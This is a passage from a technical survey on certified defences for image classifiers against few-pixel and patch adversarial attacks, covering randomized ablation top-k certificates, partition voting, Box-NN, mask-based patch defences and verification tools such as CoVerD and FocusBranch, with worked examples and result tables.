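For a rival, the adversary does the opposite, putting all of the rival's votes on x into C, where they still count on x′. The rival also gets all of B, which adds Δ to its share on x′ without changing its share on x. In general, under the lemma, the adversary ranks the copies by how much likelier they are to come from x than from x′ and fills them in that order. Here the ranking has only three levels (A, then C, then B), so this is one of the simplest cases.

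For k = 1, the result is the two-label condition, which Levine and Feizi had already proved more simply. The regions become useful for longer lists.

### Why the rivals need a joint bound

Levine and Feizi bound each label separately, which allows every rival to gain Δ. This doesn't loosen the guarantee when k = 1, since a single rival is enough to take first place. When k > 1, it counts the same votes for several rivals. Each altered copy casts only one vote, so all the rivals together can gain at most Δ.

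In the five-pixel image from the previous section, all ten two-pixel fragments get the label "cat". If an attacker repaints two pixels, "cat" keeps three votes and the attacker controls the other seven. Giving all seven to one rival puts that rival in first place. But pushing "cat" out of the top three would require at least three votes for each of three rivals, or nine in total, so "cat" stays in the top three. Bounding each rival's votes separately would not show this, because it would allow every rival seven votes at once.

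The general argument also starts from the fact that l drops off the list only if k rivals catch up with it. Pick any t of those k rivals and treat them as one combined label. By the argument about regions, the attack can raise their total share by at most Δ. The weakest of the k rivals cannot have more than the average of the chosen t, which is at most their original total plus Δ, divided by t. This limit is lowest for the t rivals with the smallest shares, and the most dangerous set of k rivals consists of the k largest. So l stays in the top k if

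p_l − Δ > min over t = 1, …, k of (S_t + Δ) / t.

Δ grows with r, and the certified radius is the largest r for which the inequality holds.

The average over all k rivals would not be enough, because surplus votes for a rival that is already far ahead can't be transferred to the others. The attacker's best strategy is to give votes to the lowest rival until it is level with the second lowest, then raise those two together until they reach the third, and so on. The t that gives the minimum is the number of rivals that receive votes.

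### A worked example

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 1,024 and e = 50, if the exact shares are again 0.50 for l and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 for its rivals, then S_1 = 0.10, S_2 = 0.25 and S_3 = 0.50.

| Changed pixels (r) | Δ | Lowest share of l | Highest share of the strongest rival | Top-3 limit, t = 1 | Top-3 limit, t = 2 | Top-3 limit, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 0.345 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
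| 3 | 0.140 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.240 | 0.195 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.318 | 0.432 | 0.282 | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.472 | 0.322 | 0.236 | 0.241 |
| 6 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.510 | 0.360 | 0.255 | 0.253 |

To stay first, l has to exceed its strongest rival. It does at two pixels (0.405 against 0.345) but not at three, so the top-1 radius is 2. To stay in the top three, l only has to exceed the smallest value in the last three columns. At five pixels it has at least 0.278, above the limit of 0.236, but at six it may have only 0.240, below the limit of 0.253, so the top-3 radius is 5.

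At five pixels, t = 2 gives the minimum. The attacker controls 0.222 of the votes, enough to lift the two lower rivals to 0.236 each, and the third rival is already at 0.25. At six pixels, the attacker can lift all three to 0.253, so t = 3 gives the minimum. Separate bounds correspond to the t = 1 column, and their certificate would stop at four pixels.

The joint bound helps more when the vote is lopsided. If every copy gets the label l, the condition becomes Δ < k/(k + 1). With e = 50, this guarantees that l stays in first place with up to 13 changed pixels and in the top three with up to 27. With separate bounds, the maximum would be 13 for a list of any length.

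The certificate for l covers only that label. With the same votes, the label with a share of 0.25 has a top-3 radius of 1, and the label with a share of 0.15 has a radius of 0. Certifying that the set of three stays the same would require a certificate for each member, so here a single changed pixel might replace one of them.

### Estimating all the shares at once

The theorem needs a lower bound for the share of l and upper bounds for its rivals, and these bounds must all hold at once. The l2 paper by Jia and colleagues compares two ways to calculate them from a sample. BinoCP calculates a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for l and uses one minus that bound as the upper bound for each rival. SimuEM calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for every label. With c labels, it applies the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound a failure probability of α/c, so the probability that at least one fails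 is at most α.

Jia and colleagues rejected two other well-known methods for simultaneous confidence intervals. One requires an expected count of at least five votes per label, which many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels don't reach. The other achieves its confidence level only approximately, but a certificate requires a firm bound.

Levine and Feizi avoided this correction, but with large samples it reduces the lower bound only slightly. If l gets 50,000 of 100,000 votes and α is 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.4951 without the correction and 0.4925 with the correction for 1,000 labels. Accepting this small reduction allows an upper bound close to the real share for a rival with few votes. In the Gaussian experiments, SimuEM certified more images at small radii and BinoCP more at large ones. A large radius requires l's share to be close to 1, which leaves hardly anything for the rivals.

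When deployed, the smoothed classifier also has to estimate the top-k list itself. The l2 paper's procedure ranks the k + 1 labels with the most votes and abstains unless it can statistically separate every neighbouring pair. It therefore abstains when the top two labels have vote counts too close to separate, even though their order does not affect which labels are on the list.

The l0 theorem also allows the bounds on vote shares to be tightened by rounding. Each vote share under ablation is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e), so one can round the lower bound for l up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, e) and the rivals' upper bounds down. In the five-pixel example with ten fragments, a lower bound of 0.61 would become 0.7. With 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, there are about 3 × 10⁸⁵ copies, and rounding has no visible effect. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and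 ImageNet. The rounding matters mainly for the proof that the certificate is tight.

### What "almost tight" means

For k = 1, Jia and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight if a tie for first place counts as a loss. For k > 1, they prove that any method using only the same vote shares could certify at most one more pixel. In the example above, the top-3 radius is 5, so no such method could certify 7.

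The extra pixel arises because ablated copies can't be divided. Proving that a certificate is tight requires constructing a base classifier that splits the attacker's votes evenly among several rival labels. Gaussian noise is continuous, so one can always cut out regions of exactly the right probability, and the l2 top-k certificate is fully tight. With whole copies, an even split may not exist, so Jia and colleagues use regions that are slightly too small and make up the difference with one more changed pixel.

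For k = 1, the later proof shows that Levine and Feizi's two-label condition was already tight, apart from the rounding, although they had not proved it. The adversary's classifier does lose Δ, so no better bound on the share of l can follow from that share alone. As far as the bound itself is concerned, this contradicts an earlier remark by Bojchevski and colleagues, who wrote that randomized ablation sacrifices tightness to save computation and gives looser guarantees.

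Their experiments used the looser 0.5 condition. Bojchevski and colleagues likewise note that the 0.5 version of their own certificate is tight for two labels but only a sufficient condition for more.

A tight certificate is the best possible one for a given randomisation, so tightness is a poor guide to which randomisation works best. Lee and colleagues' certificate for random colours is tight, yet on images it certifies far less than ablation. When Bojchevski and colleagues let the attacker change node features in a graph, the average certified radius was 2.01 for ablation and 2.03 for random flips with a tight certificate.

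### Results on images

Jia and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, keeping 50 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. They compared ablation with converted l2 certificates from Gaussian noise. They reported the best result from five noise levels for each number of pixels.

| Certified accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 top-1, converted Gaussian | 11.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
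| CIFAR-10 top-1, ablation | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 top-3, converted Gaussian | 24.4% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 top-3, ablation | 88.6% | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet top-1, converted Gaussian | 22.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet top-1, ablation | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet top-3, converted Gaussian | 32.6% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet top-3, ablation | 74.0% | 71.2% | 69.2% |

When five pixels are changed, ablation certifies that the label stays in the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet images, while the converted certificate does so for 9.0%. On CIFAR-10, the converted top-3 certificate scores below the 30% that a fixed list of three labels would get.

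The zero for first place on ImageNet at five pixels is partly due to the settings. With σ = 1, the highest noise level tested, and 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies an l2 radius of only about 3.81, and five pixels require 3.87. More noise or more copies would raise this limit, but the results are already far behind at one pixel, where the limit has no effect.

The longer list raises certified accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points, and most of the gain is already present with one changed pixel. As the number of changed pixels rises from one to five, ImageNet's top-3 accuracy falls by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for its top-1 accuracy. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from images whose true label was not ranked first even before any pixels were changed. The longer list still helps a user who wants the right answer somewhere on it, but the higher score reflects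 both an easier task and a stronger guarantee.

The theorem applies to any input made of separate features. Jia and colleagues also tested it on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes made of points. With 50 modified points, certified accuracy was 57.0% for the top label and 77.5% for the top three.

### Patches, several true labels and search results

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the joint bound, which these tables do not isolate, in a related setting. Their attacker can change every pixel inside one square patch. Their defence classifies overlapping vertical strips of the image, each 19 pixels wide, and counts each result as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide, covering about 2% of an ImageNet picture, touches at most 50 strips. Older top-k certificates compared the true label with each rival separately and so assumed 50 extra votes for each of the 999 rivals.

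The new method, CostCert, instead calculates the smallest number of votes needed to bring enough rivals level with the true label to push it off the list. If that number exceeds 50 for every position of the patch, the label is safe. This is the water-filling argument again, with whole votes and a deterministic certificate. With the same network and the same votes, CostCert raised certified top-5 accuracy from 52.1% to 66.4%. As expected, certified top-1 accuracy was the same for both methods, at 41.0%. An older method that also discards suspicious strips reached 62.2% for the top five.

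Some photographs have more than one correct label, such as one showing a dog and a bicycle. *MultiGuard* (2022) handles these with a base classifier that returns several labels for each noisy copy. It certifies a minimum number of true labels that stay among the k labels the smoothed classifier returns. It uses Gaussian noise and l2 distance, so covering arbitrary changes to a few pixels would require the same inefficient conversion.

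None of these certificates guarantees the order of the list, which the l2 paper by Jia and colleagues named as a subject for future work. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) certifies search engine rankings. The attacker owns a document outside the top K and rewrites some of its words to move it up. The certificate guarantees that this document stays outside the top K, whereas the certificate for images guarantees that one label stays in the list.

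Like ablation, the method hides random parts of the input, in this case words. It then combines a language model's votes on which of two documents fits the query better. For top-10 rankings, Liu and colleagues certified over 20% of the candidate documents against changes to up to 30% of their content. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries, the defence lowered the usual measures of ranking quality by only 1% to 2%.

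## Can sparse changes be certified without random sampling?

Randomized ablation has to estimate its vote counts because an image has too many possible fragments to classify them all. A classifier that uses only a few dozen votes can count every one, so its certificate always holds. But this requires a different classifier, which may be less accurate, take longer to train or resist fewer kinds of attack.

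### One vote per set of pixels

Feature partition aggregation, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, divides the d pixels into T non-overlapping sets and trains a separate small network on each. Each network uses only the pixels in its set, during both training and prediction, and casts one vote. Since each pixel belongs to one set, changing it can alter only one vote.

Suppose the leading label y has n_y votes and a rival z has n_z. The most an attacker can achieve with one pixel is to turn a vote for y into a vote for z, which lowers n_y by one and raises n_z by one. The gap shrinks by at most two, so after r changed pixels it is still at least

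n_y − n_z − 2r.

If a tie counts as a loss, y wins only if it has more votes than the runner-up, z. Each change can move at most one vote from y to z, so the certified radius is the largest whole number below (n_y − n_z)/2, where n_y and n_z are the original vote counts. With 41 votes against 12, half the gap is 14.5, so the radius is 14. After 14 changes the count may be 27 to 26, and after 15 it may be 26 to 27. With 42 votes against 12 the radius is still 14, because 15 changes could produce a tie at 27. Hammoudeh and Lowd settle ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed order, so they would certify 15 if y comes before z.

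The plain vote makes no use of networks that did not vote for either of the two leading labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd add a run-off, in which every network votes for whichever of the two it ranks higher. Suppose 5 of 11 networks vote "cat", 4 "dog" and 2 "deer", and the other six all rank "cat" second. In a plain vote, one changed pixel could put "dog" ahead by 5 to 4. In the run-off, "cat" leads "dog" by 7 to 4, and one changed pixel leaves it ahead by at least 6 to 5. The certificate must also check that the attacker cannot push "cat" out of the top two, which one pixel cannot do here. The run-off raised the median certified radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

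The table compares the method with ablation under the tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues. For images, the method uses the run-off. The two tabular tasks are to predict a temperature to within 3 °C and a house price to within 15%.

| Data | Method | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, 15 pixels kept | 64.7% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition, 40 networks | 75.0% | 10 |
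| CIFAR-10 | Partition, 115 networks | 62.4% | 13 |
| MNIST | Ablation, 25 pixels kept | 93.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Partition, 25 networks | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Partition, 60 networks | 87.2% | 12 |
| Temperature | Ablation, 45 features kept | 75.2% | 1 |
| Temperature | Partition, 21 models | 76.1% | 4 |
| House price | Ablation, 60 features kept | 67.2% | 1 |
| House price | Partition, 21 models | 65.5% | 3 |

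Part of the partition method's lead on tabular data comes from the choice of model. It can use decision trees, which suit such data, while Hammoudeh and Lowd had to run ablation with linear models. When they used linear models for both, the partition method's medians fell to 3 and 2, still above ablation's.

### Why fixed sets do better, and what they cost

Ablation can certify more changes than a fixed set of networks when each vote uses about the same number of pixels. With 115 networks on CIFAR-10, each network sees about nine pixels, and even a unanimous vote certifies at most 57 changes. Ablation with nine pixels per fragment could certify up to 75. This is because an attacker can put every changed pixel in a different network's set and so alter a new vote each time, whereas two changed pixels often fall into the same random fragment, where the second does no further damage. Ablation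 has the higher certified accuracy at 52 changed pixels, with 12.0% when ten pixels are kept, against 8.2% for the 115 networks. At 13 changed pixels, the 115 networks do better, with 50.0% against 47.5%.

So the partition method's lead at smaller radii must come from better votes. Each network sees its own fixed set of pixel positions, which Hammoudeh and Lowd space evenly across the image because neighbouring pixels contain largely the same information. With 25 networks on CIFAR-10, even spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random sets. Compact square sets did much worse than random ones because many contained no pixels from the centre of the image.

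A single network of the same type that sees every pixel reaches 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 33 points more than the 115 networks together. Training those networks took about 17 hours on one graphics card, compared with less than two for ablation, although they can be trained in parallel. Certifying an image takes 0.007 seconds, compared with 5.4 for ablation. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet, where training would take much longer.

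The certificate also covers poisoning. An attacker who controls r pixel positions can change them in every training image and in the test image, and still influence only r networks. This suits data from separate sources, such as a set of sensors, a few of which an attacker has taken over. But the certificate counts the distinct positions changed across all images, so an attacker who changes one pixel in each of 115 training images, at a different position each time, could reach all 115 networks. The guarantee also assumes correct training labels, because every network learns from all of them.

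### Distance to a box

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, by Pal, Vidal and Sulam, replaces the vote with a distance measurement. Their classifier, Box-NN, stores labelled boxes. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and an image lies inside the box if all its pixels are within their limits. The l0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, since those are the pixels that must change to bring the image inside. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

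Let D₁ be the distance to the nearest box and D₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel moves any of these distances by at most one, so it can raise D₁ by one and lower D₂ by one. The prediction is therefore safe for every r with

r < (D₂ − D₁)/2.

If an image of a 3 has 20 pixels outside the nearest "3" box and 47 outside the nearest box for any other digit, the certified radius is 13, because after 13 changes the distances are at worst 33 and 34, and a "3" box is still the nearest.

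The boxes come from a theory about data. *Data localization* means that a class of images places nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space of possible images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that space is a cube with volume 1. Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier withstands r changed pixels on all but a share δ of images, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its images in a set with volume at most

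C · exp(−r²/d),

where C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the classifier. For MNIST and r = 13, the exponential is 0.81, so at the radii that current methods reach, the theorem hardly restricts the data. It becomes demanding only for much larger r.

The converse needs the stronger assumption that the sets for different classes also lie far apart. If at most a share γ of each class lies within 2r pixels of the other classes' sets, then some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of images under r changes. This result motivates the search for well-separated boxes. If the assumption is false, the boxes will be close together and the certified radii will be small but still correct.

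On MNIST, Box-NN has a median certified radius of 13, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's ablation, 10 for that ablation with the tighter analysis, and 12 for the partition method with a run-off. The lead over the partition method may not be real, because the theorem requires r to be strictly below half the margin, while Pal and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy also counts images where r equals half the margin. If their experiments followed the formula, the true median could be 12.

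On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the median is 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. Pal and colleagues do not report results for the tighter analysis or the partition method on this dataset.

Box-NN certifies fewer images than the best ablation settings at small radii, so its larger certified radii come with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Its main limitation is that good boxes are hard to learn. Counting the pixels outside their limits gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow, so Pal and colleagues train on how far outside each pixel lies. They found learning harder on more complicated datasets and report no results on colour photographs. This is unsurprising, because a box sets fixed limits for each position, while an object in a photograph can appear almost anywhere and in many colours.

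### When the changed pixels are adjacent

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but all in one place. In a *patch attack*, the attacker may repaint one square of m × m pixels anywhere in the image. Any certificate for m² changed pixels covers this, but it also covers scattered changes that the attacker cannot make. That is partly why plain ablation, as noted earlier, certified at most 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch. (The settings in that test do not show ablation at its best. Hammoudeh and Lowd reached 36.4% by tuning e and using the tighter analysis.)

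Levine and Feizi's follow-up, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, keeps one connected piece of the image, either an s × s block or a band of s neighbouring columns, instead of scattered pixels. Pieces that cross the image's edge wrap around to the opposite side. An m × m patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² of the possible blocks, or m + s − 1 of the bands.

A band can take 32 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. If each band is four columns wide, it contains 128 pixels, and a 5×5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, or 25%. If ablation kept 128 scattered pixels instead, 97% of the ablated images would contain part of the patch. The network can label all 32 bands, so the vote count is exact, and a lead of more than 16 votes is enough for a certificate.

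An exact count also makes it easy to let the network abstain on a band or vote for several labels. On MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, this raised certified accuracy on the validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the band method certified 57.58% of test images against 5×5 patches and classified 83.82% correctly without an attack. Training took about 2.5 hours on one graphics card. ImageNet was much harder, and the method certified 13.9% of images against 42×42 patches, with 44.6% accuracy.

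A single changed pixel touches four bands, so the certificate for 25 adjacent pixels covers only two pixels in arbitrary places. The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape, as Hammoudeh and Lowd showed by comparing methods on every rectangle of 24 pixels. BagCert, a method designed for patches, depends less on shape.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Worst 24-pixel rectangle | Best 24-pixel rectangle | 5×5 square |
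|---|---|---|---|
| Partition with run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Ablation, tighter analysis | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Bands of columns | 0.0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 bands, so the band method cannot certify anything against it. The partition method's figure holds for any 24 pixels, including pixels split among several patches.

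### Hiding the patch instead

A network given only a narrow band of a photograph misses much of its content. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) instead gives the network nearly the whole image, masking one region at a time. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

PatchCleanser certifies an image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and mask M hides the patch. With M in place, the image is the same as the clean image under M, so the network gives the correct label whichever second mask the defender adds. If the network gives a wrong label under some other mask, adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label. The defender can therefore find the correct label by looking for a mask whose label stays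 the same under every second mask.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% accuracy without an attack. The method works with any image classifier, but the classifier must classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs with two normally trained networks. Training on masked images raised this to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image needed 666 runs of the network, which matches one run for each of 36 masks and each of their 630 pairs.

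*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks instead of pairs, and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. It assumes one rectangular patch of known size and arranges the masks so that exactly k of them hide it. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. This rule seems to return a wrong label if a patch changes exactly k of the other predictions to that label and leaves the rest correct. Unless a further condition excludes such patches, the reported figures do not carry the same guarantee as PatchCleanser's.

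PatchCleanser may recover the correct label of an image that already contains a patch, but it cannot certify that image. Its check requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, and if the patch fools the network, the mask that hides the patch produces a different label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations of up to four masks to find the label and certify it even when the patch fools the network. Against 16×16 patches on ImageNet, its certified accuracy on patched images is 35.1%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a framework for trading certified robustness against accuracy and computing time, fails completely on the same test.

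## Can an ordinary network be verified against few-pixel attacks?

The guarantees described so far need a specially built classifier, one that votes on fragments, measures distances to stored boxes or masks parts of the image. *Verification* checks whether a few changed pixels could fool an existing network, by bounding the network's outputs over every image the attacker could produce. The best current tool can often prove that a small network withstands five changed pixels in a greyscale image, usually within a few minutes.

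### Too many sets of pixels

For a fixed set of pixels, a verifier can consider all their possible shades together by letting each pixel vary over its whole range while the rest of the image stays the same. These images form a *box*, a shape that many verification tools handle well. But the attacker chooses which pixels to change, and a 28×28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. Checking them all at a million sets per second would take four weeks for a single image. For six pixels, there are 130 times as many sets.

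Verification checks the *margin*, the network's score for the predicted label minus its score for a rival label. The prediction is safe if the margin against every rival stays above zero. The networks in this work alternate weighted sums with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) adds a variable for each unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The problem is then linear apart from these on-off choices, and a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The method is sound and complete, but each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of on-off combinations.

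*Linear bound propagation* is much faster because it bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75 × (input + 1) and at least the input. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. If this function is positive for every allowed image, the margin is positive too.

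This method is sound but not complete, because the lines leave some slack. At an input of 0, the upper line is at 0.75 while the ReLU gives 0. If the input could only range from −0.2 to 3, the upper line would be at 0.19 there. A smaller set of allowed images therefore gives more accurate bounds, so verifiers that fail on a large set split it into smaller ones.

### The worst pixels for a linear function

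The last step is to find the minimum of the linear function when the attacker may change any r pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, do this exactly, without going through the sets one by one. Suppose an image has five pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the linear function is

g(x) = 4.8 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 4x₄ + 2x₅.

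To lower g as far as possible, the attacker sets a pixel with a positive weight to 0 and a pixel with a negative weight to 1.

| Pixel | Value in the image | Weight | Largest decrease in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

On the original image, g is 5. An attacker with r changes picks the r pixels with the largest decreases, so the minimum of g is 5 minus the sum of those decreases. For two pixels this gives 5 − 2.7 − 1.6 = 0.7, so the prediction is safe. For three it gives −0.5, which doesn't settle whether the prediction is safe, because the true margin may be higher than g. Pixel 4 has the largest weight but only the third-largest decrease, because it can rise by at most 0.3.

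A bound for the whole box would subtract all five decreases and give −1.2, even if the attacker could change only two pixels. Earlier versions of the sharper bound assumed a single channel with values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to any range of values and to colour pixels. The decrease for a colour pixel is the sum of the decreases for its channels.

### What the convex hull adds

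Because the l0 ball is not convex, one might expect a linear bound to lose accuracy here. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that this step loses none, by describing the ball's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it. For each pixel, let δᵢ be the distance it has moved as a fraction of the distance available in that direction. (For a colour pixel, take the largest fraction among its channels.) The hull consists of all images with

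δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_d ≤ r and every δᵢ ≤ 1.

With r = 2, the hull of the five-pixel example includes an image with all five pixels moved 40% of the way. No two-pixel attacker can produce that image, but it lowers g by only 0.4 × 6.2 = 2.48, compared with 4.3 for the best two-pixel attack. In general, no image in the hull lowers g more than the best attack does, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its hull. The sum of the r largest decreases is therefore the exact maximum decrease in g over both, and any remaining error comes from the linear bounds on the ReLUs.

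Keeping only the limit on the sum weakens the proof, even though the resulting shape has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels. The shape has sharp corners, where the attacker uses the whole budget on one pixel and moves it r times as far as its range allows. In the example, that gives 5 − 2 × 2.7 = −0.4, so the proof for two pixels fails. In tests with budgets above four pixels, this shape did worse than even the box.

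The bound over the ball is exact for a given linear function, but it often fails to verify a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on eight networks, allowing one changed pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, it verified 94 of the 97 images that an exact tool had found robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks, whose units each look at a small patch, it verified between 0 of 94 and 57 of 93. It verified no images on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

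### Checking larger sets

Since the bounds are more accurate when fewer pixels can change, a verifier can check overlapping blocks of pixels separately. If no change to the pixels in a block can alter the prediction, then no change to a subset of them can either. The blocks must form a *covering design*, which means that every set of r pixels lies entirely inside at least one block.

For seven pixels and r = 2, seven blocks of three are enough:

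{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block, so seven successful checks replace 21. If the block {1,2,3} fails, the verifier can still check the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} separately, for a total of ten checks.

Using larger blocks greatly reduces the number needed. Covering every set of five pixels in a 28×28 image takes at least 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels, or at least about 32,000 blocks of 100. Actual designs need more because some sets fall into several blocks. However, larger blocks fail verification more often and then have to be split.

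Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, chooses the block sizes by sampling. It tests random blocks of each size to estimate how often they pass and how long a check takes, then calculates which sequence of sizes should take the least time. It splits every block that fails, and if a block of only r pixels still fails, it checks that block exactly with MILP. Calzone is therefore complete as well as sound, given enough time.

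Its successor, CoVerD, allows blocks of different sizes. For example, deleting pixel 7 from the example above leaves the blocks {1,6}, {2,5} and {3,4} with two pixels and the others with three, and together they still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD starts from regular designs with more points than the image has pixels and removes the surplus. It compares candidate designs by predicting their block sizes, so it doesn't have to construct them all. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), this made verification up to 5.1 times faster on average, and CoVerD proved some images safe against six changed pixels in at most 42 minutes.

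Both tools check each block as a box. For a block of 100 pixels, this means proving that the prediction survives changes to all 100, even though the attacker can change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the l0 ball inside the block, so that the bound subtracts only the r largest decreases. Larger blocks then pass, so fewer are needed. This change made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest test cases, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

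### FocusBranch

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining restriction that all r changed pixels lie in the same block. Its verifier divides the attacks into groups called *nodes*, each with a *focus set* S of pixels and a *level* l. A node covers every attack that changes at most r − l pixels outside S. If an attack in the node changes r pixels, at least l of them must be in S, and the others can be anywhere.

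The minimum of a linear function over a node is also simple to compute. It is the value on the original image minus the l largest decreases inside S and the r − l largest decreases among all the pixels not yet used. In the five-pixel example with r = 3, S = {3,4,5} and l = 2, the two largest decreases in S are 1.2 and 0.5, and the largest of the rest is 2.7. The minimum is 5 − (1.2 + 0.5 + 2.7) = 0.6, so no attack in this node succeeds, although the bound for all three-pixel attacks together was −0.5. The verifier applies the same formula at every layer to narrow the range of each unit's input.

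If the bound for a node is not positive, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways. When S has exactly l pixels, it adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one, creating a new node for each pixel it could add. Starting from an empty focus set at level 0, the example with r = 3 goes as follows (if g stays the same throughout, whereas a real run recalculates it for every node):

1. At level 0 the bound is −0.5, so FocusBranch creates five nodes, one for each pixel.
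2. At level 1, the nodes for pixels 3 and 5 have bounds of 0.2 and 0.5 and are safe. The other three are still at −0.5.
3. At level 2, only the pairs {1,2}, {1,4} and {2,4} remain, because every other pair contains pixel 3 or pixel 5. All three pairs have a bound of −0.5.
4. At level 3, only {1,2,4} remains, and MILP has to decide whether changing those three pixels can fool the network.

This saves nothing here because there are only ten sets of three pixels. But in a 28×28 image with r = 5, a single safe node at level 1 eliminates the 15.5 billion sets of five that contain its pixel.

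When S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch splits S with a covering design and keeps the level the same. For example, if S has seven pixels and l = 2, the new focus sets can be the seven blocks of three listed earlier. These blocks only need to cover every pair of pixels in S, even if the attacker can change five pixels, because the other three may be anywhere. A 28×28 image has 306,936 pairs, and covering them all takes far fewer blocks than covering every set of five.

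The two earlier approaches are the extremes: starting at level 0 without splitting gives the bound for the whole ball, and starting at level r gives CoVerD with the improved bound. A low starting level covers many attacks at once but gives looser bounds. FocusBranch chooses the starting level for each image. It samples nodes of many sizes at each level, estimates how many would pass and how long they would take, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

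Only 7.4% of the successful proofs that Deng and colleagues report used the exact MILP solver. But the solver makes FocusBranch complete in principle, because every node that the bounds fail to verify eventually shrinks to a set of r pixels that the solver can decide.

### Results on thirteen networks

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, mostly on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image on four H100 graphics cards. They counted an image as a candidate if the network classified it correctly and nobody had found an adversarial example within the pixel budget. The table shows their combined results for the 11 networks tested at every budget from three to six pixels, all on 28×28 greyscale images.

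| Changed pixels (r) | Sets of r pixels | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 646 | 367 | 131 |

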